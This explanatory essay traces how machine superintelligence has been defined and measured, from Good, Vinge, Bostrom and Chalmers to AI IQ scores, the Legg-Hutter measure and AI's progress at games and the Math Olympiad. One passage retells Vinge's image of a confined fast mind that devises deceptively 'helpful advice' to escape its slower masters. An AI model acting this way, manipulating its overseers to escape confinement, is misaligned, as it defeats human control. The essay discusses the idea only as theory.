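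Scores have risen much higher since. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) reported in July that GPT-5.6 had scored 136 on the unpublished set, the first model to pass 130 there. Memorised answers are a much less likely explanation for that result, so it is serious evidence that language models can solve unfamiliar puzzles of this type.

On the public set, two models shared first place in April 2026 with 145, the highest score that Mensa Norway gives. Voronoi's *The Smartest AI Models in 2026* (2026) presents the small gaps between the leaders as a main finding, and Bug's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026) takes them as a sign that the best models are converging. They may be converging, but models that reach the maximum score will tie however much they differ.

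In the table that Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?* (2026) reproduces, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro has an IQ of 145 when given the pictures and 73 when given the descriptions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 does better with the descriptions, scoring 130, than with the pictures, where it scores 82. Among people, a score of 145 is in the top 1 in 740 and a score of 73 is in the bottom 4 per cent. If one person received both scores, we would suspect that something had gone wrong with the test.

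Part of the answer may lie in the procedure. As Bug explains, TrackingAI can put a question up to ten times if a model refuses to answer, and it scores the latest reply. A low score might therefore reflect refusals or muddled formatting as much as poor reasoning. Money.bg's *Какво е IQ-то на различните модели изкуствен интелект* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 Pro 130 on the unpublished puzzles and only 73 on the public ones, which is the reverse of what memorising would produce. (It is also the same 73 that Ekonomim lists for GPT-5.4 Pro, so one of them may have the wrong model.)

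Another site, AI IQ, bases its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for AI systems, rather than on an IQ test. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* describes how the site's founder, the entrepreneur Ryan Shea, groups twelve benchmarks into abstract, mathematical, programming and academic reasoning, converts each result into an "implied IQ", and takes a plain average of the four groups. In May 2026 GPT-5.5 had the highest score, about 136, while GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, scored about 75.

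AI IQ's weak point is how it converts benchmark results to IQ. Wechsler's successors test thousands of people to find out how rare a raw score is, whereas AI IQ uses "hand-calibrated difficulty curves". The site shows the shapes of these curves but hasn't published the data and exact formulas behind them, so other researchers can't check them. *AI benchmarking site maps LLMs on a human IQ scale* reports that the site calls its IQ a metaphor.

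Critics also object to giving a language model a single score when its abilities are so uneven. A commentator quoted by VentureBeat claims that GPT-5.5 has reached the top of a hard knowledge test but still fails half the time on ClockBench, which asks models to read clocks. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* likens language models to a wheel rather than a human leg, because they make mistakes that few people would, such as miscounting the letter *r* in "strawberry". The precocious children had uneven abilities too, but an examiner could safely assume that a twelve-year-old who scored 700 in SAT mathematics had basic skills such as reading a clock.

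Shea's chart is much less helpful for comparing models with people than for choosing between products, where it may be easier to use than a dozen separate tables, as his defenders say. Headlines or charts have now given three models a score of 136: o3 on the public puzzles, GPT-5.5 as its average on the benchmarks, and GPT-5.6 on the unpublished puzzles. The three are not equally able, since o3 and GPT-5.6 are 20 points apart on the unpublished set. Epoch AI, a research organisation, ties its index to models instead of people, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It calls the scale arbitrary, but anyone who saw only the numbers could easily take them for IQs.

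## How the word came to name machines, 1965 to 2014

The writers who first defined a machine beyond human intelligence specified whom it must outperform and at what, without using IQ scores. They mostly described the size of its lead only with a word such as "far" or "much". The oldest of these definitions still in common use comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War. Good called such a machine "ultraintelligent" rather than "superintelligent".

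### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Three years before he published the definition, Good described how such a machine might come about in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, but "a further small percentage increase in cost" would then produce a baby Newton or better. The engineers could educate this machine and then ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good evidently thought that the gap in intelligence between an ordinary baby and Newton was small compared with the gap between either and a lizard, a view not everyone accepts.

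*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good thereby settled the four questions that dictionary entries leave open. The term applies only to a machine, which must surpass every individual person in every intellectual activity by a wide margin, though Good did not quantify "far".

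Good had an economic reason for setting the bar above the human level. In August 1962 the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had argued on British television that nobody needs a machine that is only as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to produce human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human ability would be a waste of money, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost.

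His argument also depends on the word "all". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity is also the best designer of machines. It could design better machines than people can, including one better than itself, and that machine could do the same. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. This would not follow if he had left out machine design, because a machine might beat everyone at mathematics, law and poetry and still need human engineers to design its successor.

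Good's argument has a gap, because he compares the machine with one man at a time. A machine built by thousands of people could be a better designer than any one of them but worse than all of them together, and then it might be unable to improve on itself without help. Good's requirement that the machine "far surpass" any man makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The definition is also stricter than necessary for the argument. A machine that was excellent at designing machines but bad at poetry could start an intelligence explosion without being ultraintelligent.

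Good also estimated what an ultraintelligent machine would be worth, using the economist John Maynard Keynes as his unit. C. F. Carter had estimated that Keynes was worth £100,000 million or more to the world. Good thought the machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much, though he was unsure whether its value would be positive or negative. He arrived at this figure because such a machine might help humanity to survive indefinitely, so it doesn't mean that the machine would be a million times as clever as Keynes. He doubted that anyone would put up more than a "millikeynes", or about £100 million, to build it.

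Good had read that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a person, and he wrote, "Perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent!" He was probably joking, but he was also using the adjective more widely than his definition, which covers only machines.

### Vinge's fast dog

Vernor Vinge, the novelist whose story Campbell had rejected in the 1960s, was also a mathematician at San Diego State University. In March 1993 he presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) at a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. He quotes Good's definition but uses "superintelligence" in his own prose, without defining it. He refers to entities "with greater than human intelligence", which leaves open both the range of abilities and how far they surpass those of humans.

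Vinge's contribution was to distinguish two ways a mind could exceed the human level. One, which he calls *weak superhumanity*, is to think as a person does, only faster. He draws the distinction while disagreeing with the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could spend ten years devising "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to an escape, and those years would feel like about five minutes to the masters.

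A mind with *strong superhumanity* would differ from ours in more than speed. Vinge explains the idea with a dog. If someone sped up a dog's mind until it had lived for a thousand years, would it arrive at a single human insight? He expects the reader to say no. (Arbital's "weakly superhuman" machine, which usually beats the best human at one task, is a different thing with nearly the same name.)

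The dog is a good example of a limit that extra time doesn't remove. It is harder to say whether people have a similar limit. Unlike a dog, a person can write things down for their later self, and a thousand years of human effort has produced plenty that nobody alive at the start could have followed. But many people contributed to that, with new minds replacing the old ones, so we can infer little from it about what a single mind would do in a thousand years alone.

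Vinge admits that he can't say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like, but he suggests that such beings could exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows and copy or merge parts of themselves. No human, not even a genius, does any of these things.

### Much smarter than the best brains

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields ("practically every field"). He lists social skills and general wisdom among them, along with creativity in science. Journalists have since quoted this definition more freely than any other.

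Good's definition is impossible to satisfy if taken literally, because no machine can far surpass a careful player of noughts and crosses. Bostrom avoids this problem by writing "practically every", which allows a few exceptions, though he doesn't say how many.

The list of skills excludes machines that excel at only one thing. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, the year Bostrom wrote the first version of the paper, but it wouldn't qualify because it had no social skills. The socially limited "movie nerds" in the *Oxford English Dictionary*'s quotation wouldn't qualify either.

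He was much less strict about what the intellect is made of. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or "cultured cortical tissue", meaning brain cells grown in a laboratory, and it need not be conscious. But he ruled out companies and the scientific community, arguing that they are not intellects and do many things worse than one brain.

Bostrom later wrote a short piece for the online magazine Edge, in which superintelligence "vastly outperforms" the best human brains in "every significant" cognitive domain. "Much" has become "vastly", and the only exceptions now seem to be domains that don't matter, whereas in the paper any field could be an exception.

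### Chalmers's mouse

The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, wanted to lay out Good's argument so that critics could see exactly which step they were rejecting. For that he needed separate names for separate levels. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses three:

- *AI* is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human.
- *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
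- *AI++*, or superintelligence, is far beyond the human level. Chalmers suggests that it should be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

The comparison therefore shifts from the average person at the first level to the most intelligent person at the second. The term AI+ also names the level between genius and superintelligence, for which the dictionaries have no word.

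Chalmers argues that there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++. The second step follows Good's argument that each system designs a more intelligent one, and after enough generations the total lead is enormous. To specify how many generations are enough, Chalmers suggests treating each gain as a ratio and setting superintelligence at a fixed multiple of human intelligence, "100 times, say". If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, starting from the human level, the 49th passes that mark, because 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107.

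He also describes how this could fail. A gain of 10 per cent might allow a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Multiplying those gains together gives

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.21

so such a series would never get more than about 21 per cent above its starting point, however long it continued. There would be AI+ for ever and no AI++. By Good's definition, whether the machines had become ultraintelligent would depend on whether 21 per cent is "far".

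These sums assume that intelligence is a quantity with distances and ratios, which IQ scores don't measure. Chalmers acknowledges that this is a simplifying assumption. He adds that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another that stretches or squeezes the same scale, so the measure has to match what people ordinarily mean by "much more intelligent". The comparison with a mouse gives readers a distance they can picture, but only if they accept that mice and physicists belong on one scale.

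For readers who don't believe in a single scale of intelligence, Chalmers offers a version of the argument that doesn't rely on the concept. It needs only an ability, such as programming, that helps its owner build systems with more of the same ability, and other abilities that tend to improve with it. Those others might be the ones we care about, such as doing science. He says that a correlation between abilities in people needn't hold elsewhere, including in machines. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo made the same objection to IQ tests for machines two years later.

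He also measures intelligence entirely by behaviour. For this argument he sets aside whether a machine is conscious, as Bostrom had, because a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world either way.

### The definition of 2014

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (p. 22, quoted in a study guide from the online *Superintelligence Reading Group*).

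| | Surpasses whom | In which abilities | By how much | Bearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | "any man however clever" | all intellectual activities | "far" | a machine |
| Vinge, 1993, weak | a human-equivalent mind | speed of thought | a million times, in his example | a machine, a network or an enhanced human |
| Vinge, 1993, strong | humans | not specified | a "profound" difference | the same |
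| Bostrom, 1998 | "the best human brains" | practically every field | "much" | any intellect |
| Chalmers, 2010, AI+ | the most intelligent human | intelligence, on one measure | any margin | an artificial system, including a brain with implants |
| Chalmers, 2010, AI++ | the most intelligent human | intelligence, on one measure | as far as a human exceeds a mouse | the same |
| Bostrom's book, 2014 | "humans" | virtually all domains of interest | "greatly" | any intellect |

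This wording is less clear than the older one because it no longer mentions the best brains. Read strictly, "the cognitive performance of humans" could mean typical performance, an ambiguity shared with Dictionary.com's entry. Bostrom can hardly have meant that, since gifted people would then count as superintelligent, and his book's warnings about the fate of humanity weren't about them.

*Superintelligence* also drops "general wisdom" from the definition, and here Bostrom gives a reason. In a passage about large organisations, he advises against combining every admirable trait into one concept of mental functioning, and writes that powerful information-processing systems can exist that are "neither inherently good nor reliably wise". A machine that outwitted everyone but had terrible judgement about what was worth doing was a doubtful case under the 1998 definition, but the book allows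 it to count as superintelligent.

The phrase "of interest" is new, and Bostrom doesn't say whose interest counts. It excludes noughts and crosses, which few people care about, but it also lets readers choose which domains to include. A software company might regard a machine as superintelligent for every purpose it cares about, even if the machine can't comfort a grieving person.

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence complained in *machine learning futures 6* (2016) that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* never defines intelligence. Lawrence defines it as the use of information to take decisions that save energy in pursuit of a given task. His complaint is fair, given the book's title. Still, Bostrom's definition compares performance in particular domains, and we can judge who is better at chemistry or negotiation without first agreeing on what intelligence is. Chalmers had taken essentially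 the same approach four years before Bostrom's book. Under this approach, whether something counts as superintelligent depends on which domains are on the list.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

The book divides superintelligence into three forms. A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a reader's notes on the book, quotes Bostrom's simplest example, a whole brain emulation, which is a program that copies the workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave like it. At 10,000 times the speed of a biological brain, an emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

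A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many general domains, far exceeds that of anything that exists now. Bostrom imagines a "MegaEarth" with our technology and a million times our population. If a Newton or an Einstein appears once in every ten billion people, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once. Bostrom counts this civilisation as a superintelligence, even though none of its members would be more than a human genius.

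In the LessWrong forum discussion *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, one participant objects that we do not have a thousand Mozarts or a thousand Beethovens today. Another replies that many modern prodigies could probably match the young Mozart's technical tricks. The participants also notice that Bostrom's main definition compares a superintelligence with humans, but that the collective form must surpass existing groups of humans too. AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* uses the same standard for the collective form, which present-day companies don't meet.

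The third form is *quality superintelligence*. The reading group's summary, *Superintelligence 5*, describes it as a mind that can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice can't, though it isn't necessarily faster. Bostrom compares people with other animals. A chimpanzee lacks our kind of grammatical language, and it would not acquire one by thinking faster or by joining a larger troop. A quality superintelligence would have some ability that we lack as chimpanzees lack language. This is the same idea as Vinge's strong superhumanity, and Bostrom, like Vinge, has difficulty saying what the ability would be.

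Bostrom separates what each form can do directly from what it can do by first building something else. He thinks all three could gain the same abilities in the long run, since a fast mind, for example, could use its extra time to design a better one. Their direct abilities differ. A collective of many small minds does well on tasks that can be divided into parts, but not every problem can be. *Superintelligence* suggests that a quality superintelligence, and perhaps a fast one, might solve problems that a collective could not.

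### Would a faster genius count?

A year contains about 525,960 minutes. A mind running 10,000 times faster therefore lives through a year in

525,960 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 53 minutes

and through a fifty-year career in a little under two days. Suppose the mind is an emulation of John von Neumann. On Monday morning someone gives it a problem that would have occupied the real von Neumann for the rest of his life, and it has the answer by Wednesday.

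Under Chalmers's definition, a sped-up version of von Neumann's mind is no more intelligent than von Neumann was. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so he doesn't count an increase in speed alone. Vinge would call the faster mind superhuman, but only weakly, and he thought that most speculation about superintelligence had gone wrong by considering only this weak form. Bostrom counts it fully as superintelligence.

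Whether the fast von Neumann is more than a genius depends largely on whether the comparison has a deadline. If the work is due by Friday, he beats every living mathematician so badly that it would be odd to call him merely a genius. With no time limit, he can solve exactly what the original could have solved with enough years and patience. We usually judge human ability under a time limit, in exams and in careers, so it would be strange to ignore speed completely in a machine. But two minds that can reach the same answers seem equally deep, even if one gets there first.

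The original mind also matters. Bostrom describes the speed form in terms of "a human intellect", which could be an average one. An emulation of an average accountant could finish a year's accounts in a morning, but it is far from clear that it would discover general relativity even in ten thousand years, and physics is presumably a domain of interest. A fast average mind might therefore be a speed superintelligence and still fail the book's main definition.

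A fast mind would gain least on tasks where it had to wait for people or physical processes. In the emulation's time, a colleague who took a minute to answer a question would take about a week, and a laboratory culture left for ten hours overnight would take more than eleven years. *Superintelligence 5* mentions Bostrom's partial remedies, in which the mind works in a virtual environment or has a very tiny body. Neither would make bacteria grow faster, so the emulation would have a much greater lead in mathematics than in microbiology.

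### People who would qualify

Good's definition requires a machine, but he also considered a biological fallback. He wrote in 1962 that if machines turned out to have a ceiling, the main hope of explosive progress would lie in "specially bred men and women". He thought a ceiling was unlikely, and added that if there was one, artificially bred geniuses might find a way past it.

Later definitions included altered humans. Vinge lists four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, large networks together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He expected combining person and computer to be an easier route than pure AI. He thought that even in 1993 someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. Bostrom's 1998 definition allows any kind of intellect. The notes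 *Superintellignce* reproduce the table of contents of his book, which includes "Biological cognition" as one of the five paths to superintelligence.

Of the four, only Chalmers deals with the problem of enhanced humans. If scientists enhanced people's brains by genetics, drugs or surgery, those people would still be human, at least for a while, so human intelligence would have risen without anyone exceeding it. Chalmers avoids this by setting the baseline at *current* human standards. By that rule, a woman whom geneticists had made far cleverer than everyone else would be above the human level even though she was human.

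She might still not be AI+. Chalmers counts a brain with implants as artificial, but he says it isn't obvious that a wholly biological brain should count, even if its parts are artificially enhanced. For Bostrom, she would be a superintelligence either way if she greatly exceeded everyone else in virtually every domain, and she would also be a person of exceptional intelligence.

### From "ultra" to "super"

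Newspapers used "superintelligence" about machines well before Vinge's essay. The earliest example that Nerlich found in Nexis, a database of news articles, is a 1977 review of Algis Budrys's novel *Michaelmas*, in which an artificial intelligence called Domino has grown out of a telephone gadget. A 1981 article announced a debate on "creating superintelligence" and discussed whether people should build extremely intelligent machines. Nexis holds few newspapers from before the late 1970s, so it may be missing earlier uses.

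In the academic literature, the change is visible wherever someone restates Good. Vinge and Chalmers both quote his definition, then use "superintelligence" themselves. Oxford Martin School's *The Singularity* (2010), which announces a lecture by Chalmers, describes Good's intelligence explosion as a rapid transition "to superintelligence". In Chalmers (2012), *The singularity*, a reply to his critics, the summary replaces AI++ with "superintelligence (intelligence of far greater than human levels)". This is the capacity sense of the word, whereas Bostrom's definitions describe a being.

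None of them explains the choice of word. Good's usual phrase, "ultraintelligent machine", doesn't cover a network of people or a surgically improved brain, which may have counted against it. He also wrote "ultraintelligence", but as the name of an ability that a machine might exhibit. "Superintelligence" had the advantage of already being in the language, where it had been used to mean a being. Vinge closes his essay with Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes once it is beyond our comprehension, so the 1822 sense was perhaps still close to what he meant.

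The word was rare until Bostrom's book. Using Google's Ngram Viewer, which charts how often words appear in printed books, Nerlich found that the frequency of "superintelligence" stayed low until around 2014 and then rose sharply. News coverage in Nexis first increased at about the same time, then rose almost vertically around 2022. She links the first increase to the book and the second, probably, to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

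The dates fit, but other things happened in those years, and a chart of one word can't separate their effects. Nerlich doesn't report a search for "ultraintelligence", so her figures show that "superintelligence" became common, but not that it replaced Good's term. The evidence that it did is in the texts. Raw counts also don't separate uses of the word for machines from uses for gods or gifted children, or discussions of the idea from mentions of a title. On Google Trends, which tracks searches, the word peaked in 2020, when the comedy film *Superintelligence* came out.

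## Whether intelligence has a scale that continues past people

Chalmers's threshold of 100 times human intelligence requires a measure that can be multiplied, which IQ is not. Legg and Hutter (2007) had already proposed one that might work, in *Universal Intelligence*. It gives any agent, whether a person, a dog or a program, a score that doesn't depend on how other agents perform.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

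Legg and Hutter gathered definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions.
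- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. A game of chess is one, and so is guessing how many of two coins will land heads.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
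- K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen "reference machine". A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A long random string has high complexity.
- Υ (a capital upsilon) is the agent's *universal intelligence*.

Legg and Hutter halve an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity. They couldn't weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many, and they favoured simple ones because they regard Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, as part of intelligence. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, but its next value is 58, which an examiner would mark wrong.

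*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The objection seems reasonable, because people's preference for simple patterns doesn't imply that success in one environment should count about a thousand times as much as success in another whose description is ten bits longer.

### Two environments and two agents

Suppose E contained only two environments, both of which Legg and Hutter describe. In each, the agent has two buttons, and rewards shrink over time. In the first, Alternation, the agent receives 2^(−k) in cycle k if its last two actions were different, and nothing if they were the same. The second is a playground slide. The agent receives 2^(−k−4) for resting at the bottom and nothing for climbing, but in the cycle after a climb it slides down and receives 2^(−k), whichever button it presses.

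An agent called the alternator presses the buttons in turn, starting with "rest", while the climber only ever presses "climb". Because the first action affects the reward in cycle 2, Alternation has two actions to compare only from cycle 3 onwards. The alternator therefore earns 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + … = 1/4 in Alternation, and the climber earns nothing. On the slide, the climber earns 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/128 + … = 1/6. The alternator earns 1/64 there by resting once, then 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/12 by sliding down every second cycle, for a total of about 0.099.

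The weights depend on the lengths of the programs. If Alternation takes 3 bits and the slide takes 5, their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, though real programs would be much longer. On a different reference machine, the slide might have the shorter program.

| Agent | Reward in Alternation | Reward on the slide | Υ with lengths 3 and 5 | Υ with lengths 5 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternator | 0.250 | 0.099 | 0.0343 | 0.0202 |
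| Climber | 0 | 0.167 | 0.0052 | 0.0208 |

The alternator is far more intelligent than the climber on the first machine and slightly less intelligent on the second, though neither agent has changed. Switching machines can change a weight by a factor of at most 2^n, where n is the length in bits of the program one machine needs to imitate the other. For a 100-bit program, that limit is about 10^30. Legg and Hutter acknowledge the problem. They expect the choice of machine to matter little for highly intelligent agents, provided that both machines are simple, but admit that nobody has found an elegant way to choose the machine.

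A third agent that also alternated but began with "climb" would earn the maximum in both environments without learning anything. The real sum has to include so many environments because a fixed routine that suits two of them will do badly in most of the others.

For the same reason, specialised programs score poorly. Legg and Hutter work out that the chess computer Deep Blue has less universal intelligence than a very basic program that remembers which actions have led to rewards after which observations. A chess program might count as a superintelligence under Merriam-Webster's wording, but it ranks near the bottom on this measure.

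The measure also ignores speed of thought. The environment waits for the agent's next action, so an emulation of von Neumann running 10,000 times faster would get the same score as the original. An agent scores higher if it needs fewer attempts to learn, but not if it needs less computing power. Legg and Hutter left out computing power on purpose. They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

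### The top of the scale

The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined a few years earlier. AIXI considers every environment that fits what it has observed, gives more weight to the simple ones, and chooses the action with the greatest expected future reward. Nobody can build it, because it would need to compute K (Kolmogorov complexity), which no program can do in general.

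The weights add up to no more than 1, as do the rewards in any one environment, so even AIXI scores at most 1. This is a problem for Chalmers's suggestion, because nothing can be 100 times as intelligent as a person on this scale if people score more than 0.01. That score may not be hard to reach, because some simple environments give any agent the full reward, whatever it does.

Nobody knows what people would score. Legg and Hutter think a person would do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for processing what we sense. They wonder whether some learning programs might do about as well as people across all the other environments.

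They present Υ as a definition rather than a test, since no one can calculate it. Calculating Υ requires K, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, and no program can work out K for every string. Suppose one could. A programmer could then use it in another program, a few thousand bits long, that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose K is above a million bits. But by definition, no program that short can print that string, so a program that works out K for every string can't exist.

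A tester could still estimate an agent's score by generating random environments, trying the agent in each, and weighting each result by the length of the environment's program. Legg and Hutter suggest replacing K with a computable measure that also counts how long a program takes to run. The estimate would depend on the sample, and an agent could score well by being good at the environments that happened to be in it.

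In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Legg and Hutter, still use the measure to picture a continuum from human-level AI through superintelligence to AIXI. They don't mean the score literally and don't calculate it for any system. They also point out another difficulty: AIXI starts without any knowledge, so a fair comparison with a trained system would require giving AIXI the same training data. Comparing AIXI with an adult mathematician would presumably require giving it the equivalent of the mathematician's decades of learning.

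They also suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could count only tasks of current and future human interest. This would make the score more relevant, but it would also make the measure depend on human interests, when its main attraction was leaving people out.

### Einstein and the village idiot

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since around 2000, makes a claim about where people stand on the scale that doesn't depend on measuring intelligence exactly. His 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* describes two diagrams from his lectures. The first shows intelligence as we see it in everyday life, with the "village idiot" at one end of a line and Einstein at the other. The second shows the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, with the last two almost touching, and the line continues far to the right.

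As evidence, Yudkowsky points out that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he calls any genetic differences between them "engine tweaks". Either man differs much more in design from a chimpanzee, which, he adds, couldn't tell the two men apart. If he is right, a superintelligence could differ from a genius far more than the genius differs from any other person, so "like Einstein, only more so" would be a poor description of it.

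The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the second diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was astonished. He expected to find something like a "Jupiter brain" there, a planet-sized computer, which he had read about at twelve. He admits that arguing from science fiction is a fallacy.

He has a better argument that the scale has room above people: human brains are bad at science. He thinks they evolved for hunting and for arguing over who got the most meat. An important insight may take only five minutes to have. Someone who had one every five minutes, sixteen hours a day, would have 5,760 in a month, and no scientist comes close. People also need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers.

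Yudkowsky makes two claims, that people are close together in intelligence and that there is a lot of room above them. Either could be true without the other. Even if Einstein is far above the village idiot, a machine could be further still above Einstein. And if all people are close together, they might all be near the top of the scale. The argument about inefficient brains supports only the second claim.

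### The case for a wide human range

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, argues the opposite in *The range of human intelligence*. It compares people by how well they perform rather than by how their brains are built, and by that standard the differences are large. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100. In 1957 William Shockley found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive.

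Shockley explained that someone who publishes ten times as many papers needn't have ten times the ability. Publishing a paper takes several separate skills, such as choosing a good problem and knowing when to stop. If these skills multiply together, someone who is 50 per cent better at each of eight skills will produce nearly 26 times as much (1.5⁸). Small differences between brains could therefore produce large differences in results, so Yudkowsky and AI Impacts could both be right.

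AI Impacts thinks similar anatomy is weak evidence of similar performance. Runners' bodies all have the same basic design, but the fastest people run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners. A brain-dead person may have nearly the same brain structure as a healthy one. It is also usually easier to make a machine worse by breaking a random part than to improve it by adding one. Similarly, everyone is born with some harmful new mutations, and if these affect the brain, people will differ in ability whether or not a better brain is easy to design.

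This last argument also weakens AI Impacts' own evidence. If people would vary in intelligence anyway, the size of that variation can't show how hard it is to build something more intelligent than Einstein. AI Impacts accepts this and doesn't try to estimate how far intelligence could extend beyond the human range.

### How long machines took to pass us

The history of AI provides another way to test whether people are close together on the scale of intelligence. If they are, a machine that matches someone who is poor at a task should soon overtake the best person at it. AI Impacts has dated both events for several tasks.

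| Task | Part of the human range | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner to superhuman | about 50 years |
| English draughts (checkers) | beginner to superhuman | about 33 to 38 years |
| Go | beginner to superhuman | over 30 years |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | beginner to high professional | about 21 years |
| ImageNet, sorting photographs into categories | untrained to trained person | 3 years |

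Programs also took less time to reach the beginner's level than to get from there to the top. In English draughts, the first stage took less than ten years and the second more than 33 (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*). In Go, the first took less than 19 years and the second more than 30 (Grace 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*). In StarCraft, the first stage took almost no time (AI Impacts 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*). Yudkowsky's diagram would lead us to expect the reverse, since it places most of the distance to Einstein below the village idiot.

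He can reasonably reply that these programs never covered most of that distance. A draughts program doesn't need to see the board, walk to the table or understand what a game is. Evolution had to solve all of these problems before even a village idiot could exist. AI Impacts allows that general intelligence may behave differently from skill at board games.

The time AI takes to get from one level of ability to another is also a poor measure of the gap between them if the rate of progress changes. Go programs improved slowly for decades, mostly through the work of hobbyists and small research groups. Then DeepMind put far more money and hardware into the problem. Within six months, programs went from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, as the blogger Scott Alexander describes in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*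 (2017).

Chess has a measure of skill that doesn't involve time, the Elo rating, which is calculated from a player's results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent does. AI Impacts puts beginners at about 800 and the world champion at about 2,800. The champion's lead of 2,000 points implies odds of 10^(2000/400), or 100,000 to 1. The best programs are rated roughly 3,600, about 800 points above the champion, which implies odds of 100 to 1.

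On the Elo scale for chess, the human champion is further above a beginner than the best program is above the champion. The programs' ratings are less certain, since they come mainly from games between programs. Elo also measures who wins rather than how deeply a player understands the position, and chess has a ceiling, which is perfect play.

A draughts program overtook the best human players in 1994, and play reached its ceiling only thirteen years later, when researchers solved the game. In Go, there was certainly some room left above the best human players. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017, and five months later a newer version beat that version in 89 games out of 100, a lead of about 360 Elo points.

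### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a better test than a board game, because mathematics is open-ended and no single trick solves all the problems. Each year, secondary-school students in the contest have two sessions of four and a half hours each to solve six problems, worth 7 points each, for a maximum of 42.

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its programs AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had scored 28 on that year's problems, one point short of a gold medal. The score was the company's own claim, although it had asked two respected mathematicians to mark the solutions. People had first translated the problems into a formal language, and the programs took up to three days to solve some of them.

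A year later OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a score of 35, exactly enough for gold. Their models had read the problems in ordinary English and worked within the contest's time limit. OpenAI's result was again the company's own claim, based on marking by three former medallists. The Olympiad's official markers confirmed Google's score, but the organisers said they couldn't verify the companies' methods, including how much computing power they used. Both models failed to solve the sixth problem, while five students got full marks. Researchers at ETH Zurich tested models then available to the public, and the best scored 13, too low even for bronze.

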